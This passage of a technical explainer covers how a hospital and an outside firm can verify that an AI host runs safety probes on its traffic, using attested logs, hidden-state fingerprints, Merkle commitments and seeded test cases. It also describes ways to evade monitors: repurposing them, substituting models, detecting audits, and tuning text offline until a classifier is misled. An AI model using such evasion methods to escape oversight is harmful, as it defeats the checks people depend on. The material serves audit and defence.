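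For the hospital, encryption is worthwhile only if the firm refuses to show its probe to the host. If the firm is willing to share it, the host can run the probe, which hides the same data from the firm with almost no overhead. Encrypting the whole model would also stop the host from reading the messages, but this is far from practical. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* reports 1.86 hours for a single example on one large GPU.

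### Limiting what the monitor may look for

The hospital may trust the host's security and still worry about what the host monitors. The host could change a system that looks for weapons research to look for patients' political views, and the hospital couldn't tell. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that the monitoring party and the monitored party both sign a plan, which an open-source language model carries out in an attested environment. The environment evaluates only questions in the plan, and both parties must sign any change.

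A LessWrong post about the same project, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, gives more detail. The plan lists the inputs, the outputs, and each step of the computation, including the exact prompts and code. In one example, the first step checks the AI company's question against its published monitoring policy. The language model then applies the question to the chats, and the last steps remove personal information before the company receives the result. The parties can also agree to release only one bit per run, a yes or a no. This is a strict limit for one conversation, but ten thousand runs a day could release 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of text.

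The system suits customers who don't want the AI company to retain their data. The company stores the conversations in encrypted form, and only the attested environment has the key. The classifier can then look for harm that develops over several messages, which is impossible if the company deletes each message after answering it. According to the post, this is no longer zero retention, since the encrypted records exist and could leak.

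If the classifier makes a mistake, the flagged party can appeal by giving the classifier more context inside the environment. A public ledger records each appeal, so repeated attempts to find wording that passes are visible. Prompt injection is harder to prevent. Because the classifier is open source, a dishonest party can test text on its own copy until it finds some that misleads the classifier.

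The proposed classifier reads text. If it read hidden states instead, the plan would have to name the exact model, layer, token positions and probe. The hidden states would also have to come from inside the environment, where either the model itself runs or a copy replays the transcript. If the host supplied them from outside, attestation would prove only that the probe scored whatever numbers it received. One commenter on the post raises the same objection to letting the parties submit their own data, since they could tamper with it first.

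The third change is in what the hospital signs. The hospital can read a prompt that asks about weapons and decide whether to sign it, but it can't tell from 8,192 weights whether a probe detects weapons or political views. It would have to sign the training data and the training program instead, and let the attested environment train the probe. It could also require tests on political conversations, which shouldn't raise the score. Unlike a prompted monitor, a linear probe has no instructions for a malicious message to override, although an attacker could still look for wording that lowers its score.

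### Checking the host's log

When the host reports that its monitor processed all of the hospital's traffic, the simplest check is to compare the number of entries in the monitor's log with the number of conversations the hospital sent. If the hospital sent 10,000 conversations and the log has 9,100 entries, the coverage is 91%. The host could add or change entries afterwards, so the log needs protection against editing.

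A common method links each entry to the one before:

eₙ = Hash(eₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

The record could contain the request's number, a hash of its tokens, the versions of the model and probe, the score and the time. If someone changes record 500, e₅₀₀ and every later value change. The host sends the latest value to the hospital every hour, so it can't rewrite earlier records without contradicting a value the hospital already has.

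This method protects an entry from later changes but doesn't show that the entry was true when the host wrote it. An **attested log** provides evidence of that, because the program in the trusted environment writes and signs the entries. *INTCC* (2026) describes such a system for people who work interactively with sensitive data. Attestation covers the program's state at launch, and a signed trace links each later operation to the attested program. The program can also prove that the trace followed the agreed policy without revealing the trace. *INTCC* doesn't certify each low-level step of a computation.

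Requests that never reach the environment don't appear in its log, so the program should sign every reply, and the hospital's software should reject any reply without a signature. The signatures give the hospital good evidence that the monitor ran on its own traffic. They work less well for a monitor meant to catch misuse, because a customer who wants to write malicious software won't complain about a missing signature.

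### Fingerprints of hidden states

Without special hardware, a third party can check a host by recomputing part of its work. Exact proofs are too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. In TOPLOC's method, the host records a short **fingerprint** of its hidden states, and a verifier replays the text and compares the results with the fingerprint.

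Rounding differs between machines, so ordinary hashes wouldn't match even if the host were honest. Ong and colleagues found that rounding mostly disturbs small entries, so TOPLOC takes the last layer's hidden state once every 32 tokens and keeps only its 128 largest entries. It treats each entry's position and value as a point, finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and stores the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the positions and values directly. For the hospital's 10 million tokens, that comes to about 80 MB a day.

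The verifier counts how many of the 128 entries have a different order of magnitude in its own run, and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 do. TOPLOC made no errors in tests. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28 entries. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt made at least 67 differ, and using a different model made at least 125 differ.

Later tests were less favourable. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC detected 82.6% of manipulations, compared with 96.0% for its own method. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small changes such as quantisation. They multiply the hidden state by a random matrix P with only a few rows and compare the results:

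f = Ph and distance = |f_host − f_verifier|

This method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original with an AUROC above 0.999, using fingerprints from two tokens. Its fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier ones.

A fingerprint shows that a text and its hidden states belong together, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could have a cheaper model write the reply, then run that reply through the advertised model to produce a valid fingerprint. Their other method detects this by having the host and the verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens, so an honest host's tokens match the verifier's more than 98% of the time. This method needs no fingerprint, but it takes about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation.

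None of these methods shows that the host ran a probe. But a probe's raw score, w · h + b, can serve as a fingerprint, like the output of a matrix P with one row. If the host logs the raw score for every token, the firm can recompute the scores for a sample of conversations and compare them. Matching scores show that the host ran the right probe on the right layer. They are weak evidence about whether the host quantised the model, because quantisation usually changes probe scores very little.

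The host must commit to its scores before it learns which conversations the firm will check. Otherwise, it could calculate scores for only those conversations. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a **Merkle tree**, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The host publishes this hash with each reply. The verifier then picks token positions at random, and the host must reveal records for those positions that match the published hash.

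Liu's records contain the 32 strongest sparse autoencoder features at each position. In tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the method detected all 17 simulated attempts to pass off a different or modified model as the advertised one. The same attempts all succeeded against a method that requires evidence only after the reply. Liu's method sends 224 bytes per request and adds at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server processes 32 requests together, but 18.5% for a single request. A host can still cheat by running both the advertised model and the substitute, though it then saves no money.

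The verifier can check only a sample of the outputs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project in which volunteers' computers generated text for a shared model and TOPLOC checked their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and the volunteers didn't know which outputs the project would check. The outside firm could spot-check the hospital's traffic in the same way, but it would need the text of each conversation it checked. To protect patients, the firm should check invented conversations, or the hospital should run the checks itself.

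### Sending test cases through live traffic

**Seeded test cases** cover every step from the request to the alarm. The firm writes conversations that the monitor should flag, sends them through the hospital's account mixed in with real ones, and checks whether the alarms arrive.

Suppose 10% of the traffic bypasses the monitor because one group of servers lacks the probe. Each test case has a 90% chance of reaching a monitored server, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The test therefore reveals the gap with a probability of

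1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

Smaller gaps need many more cases:

| Unmonitored traffic | Chance that 30 cases reveal the gap | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the monitor flags every test case it receives. If it missed 5% of them, 30 cases would produce one or two missing alarms even with full coverage. The firm should therefore test coverage with cases that score far above the threshold on its own copy of the model. It would need harder cases to measure recall.

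The cases must also be independent. If the firm sends all 30 in one minute, they may all reach the same servers. It should spread them over different days, regions and types of request, including long conversations, streamed replies and messages that repeat a cached prefix, where a faulty installation is most likely to lose hidden states.

A host that recognises the tests can treat them specially. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking which model a provider runs, the auditor behaves like an ordinary user, and the provider returns a commitment to its calculations with every reply. The auditor reveals itself only after receiving the commitment, and then demands proof for that request. The firm could demand the probe's score and log entry in the same way. Someone at the host who doesn't run the monitor should know about the tests in advance, so that the host doesn't suspend the hospital's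 account.

Seeded cases should also test the review that follows an alarm. A host under pressure to save money is more likely to cut back on reviewers than on the probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

### What a host should report

AI companies already test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, but they publish too little about the results. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic check their own agents' work after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if the employees notice only obvious cases.

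A high figure for one stage can hide large losses elsewhere. Suppose a host monitors 90% of its traffic, its probe flags 90% of harmful sessions, its reviewing model passes on 95% of those and its staff escalate 80% of what they receive. Then

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 62%

The host could truthfully advertise a recall of 90% while 38 of every 100 harmful sessions led to no action.

GovAI recommends that companies report figures for each stage. Adapted to a host with an activation monitor, the report should include:

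- **Coverage:** the share of requests that the monitor processed, separately for each model, type of deployment and route.
- **Tests that reach a person:** the share of seeded cases that get through all automated stages to human review.
- **Tests that people escalate:** the share of those cases that reviewers treat as serious.
- **Delay:** the time from a harmful reply or action to its detection.
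- **Realism:** how the host made its test cases, and how closely they resemble real attacks.

The host should also report the number of seeded cases used to calculate each figure, the versions of the model and probe, and every period when the monitor was off. The hospital can check the coverage figure against its own count of requests, and the outside firm can check the test results against its own seeded cases.

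The next software update can make any of these figures outdated. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* therefore recommends that auditors return periodically to confirm that each check is still connected to the live system. They can also look for routes that the checks don't cover, such as a new server missing from the log.
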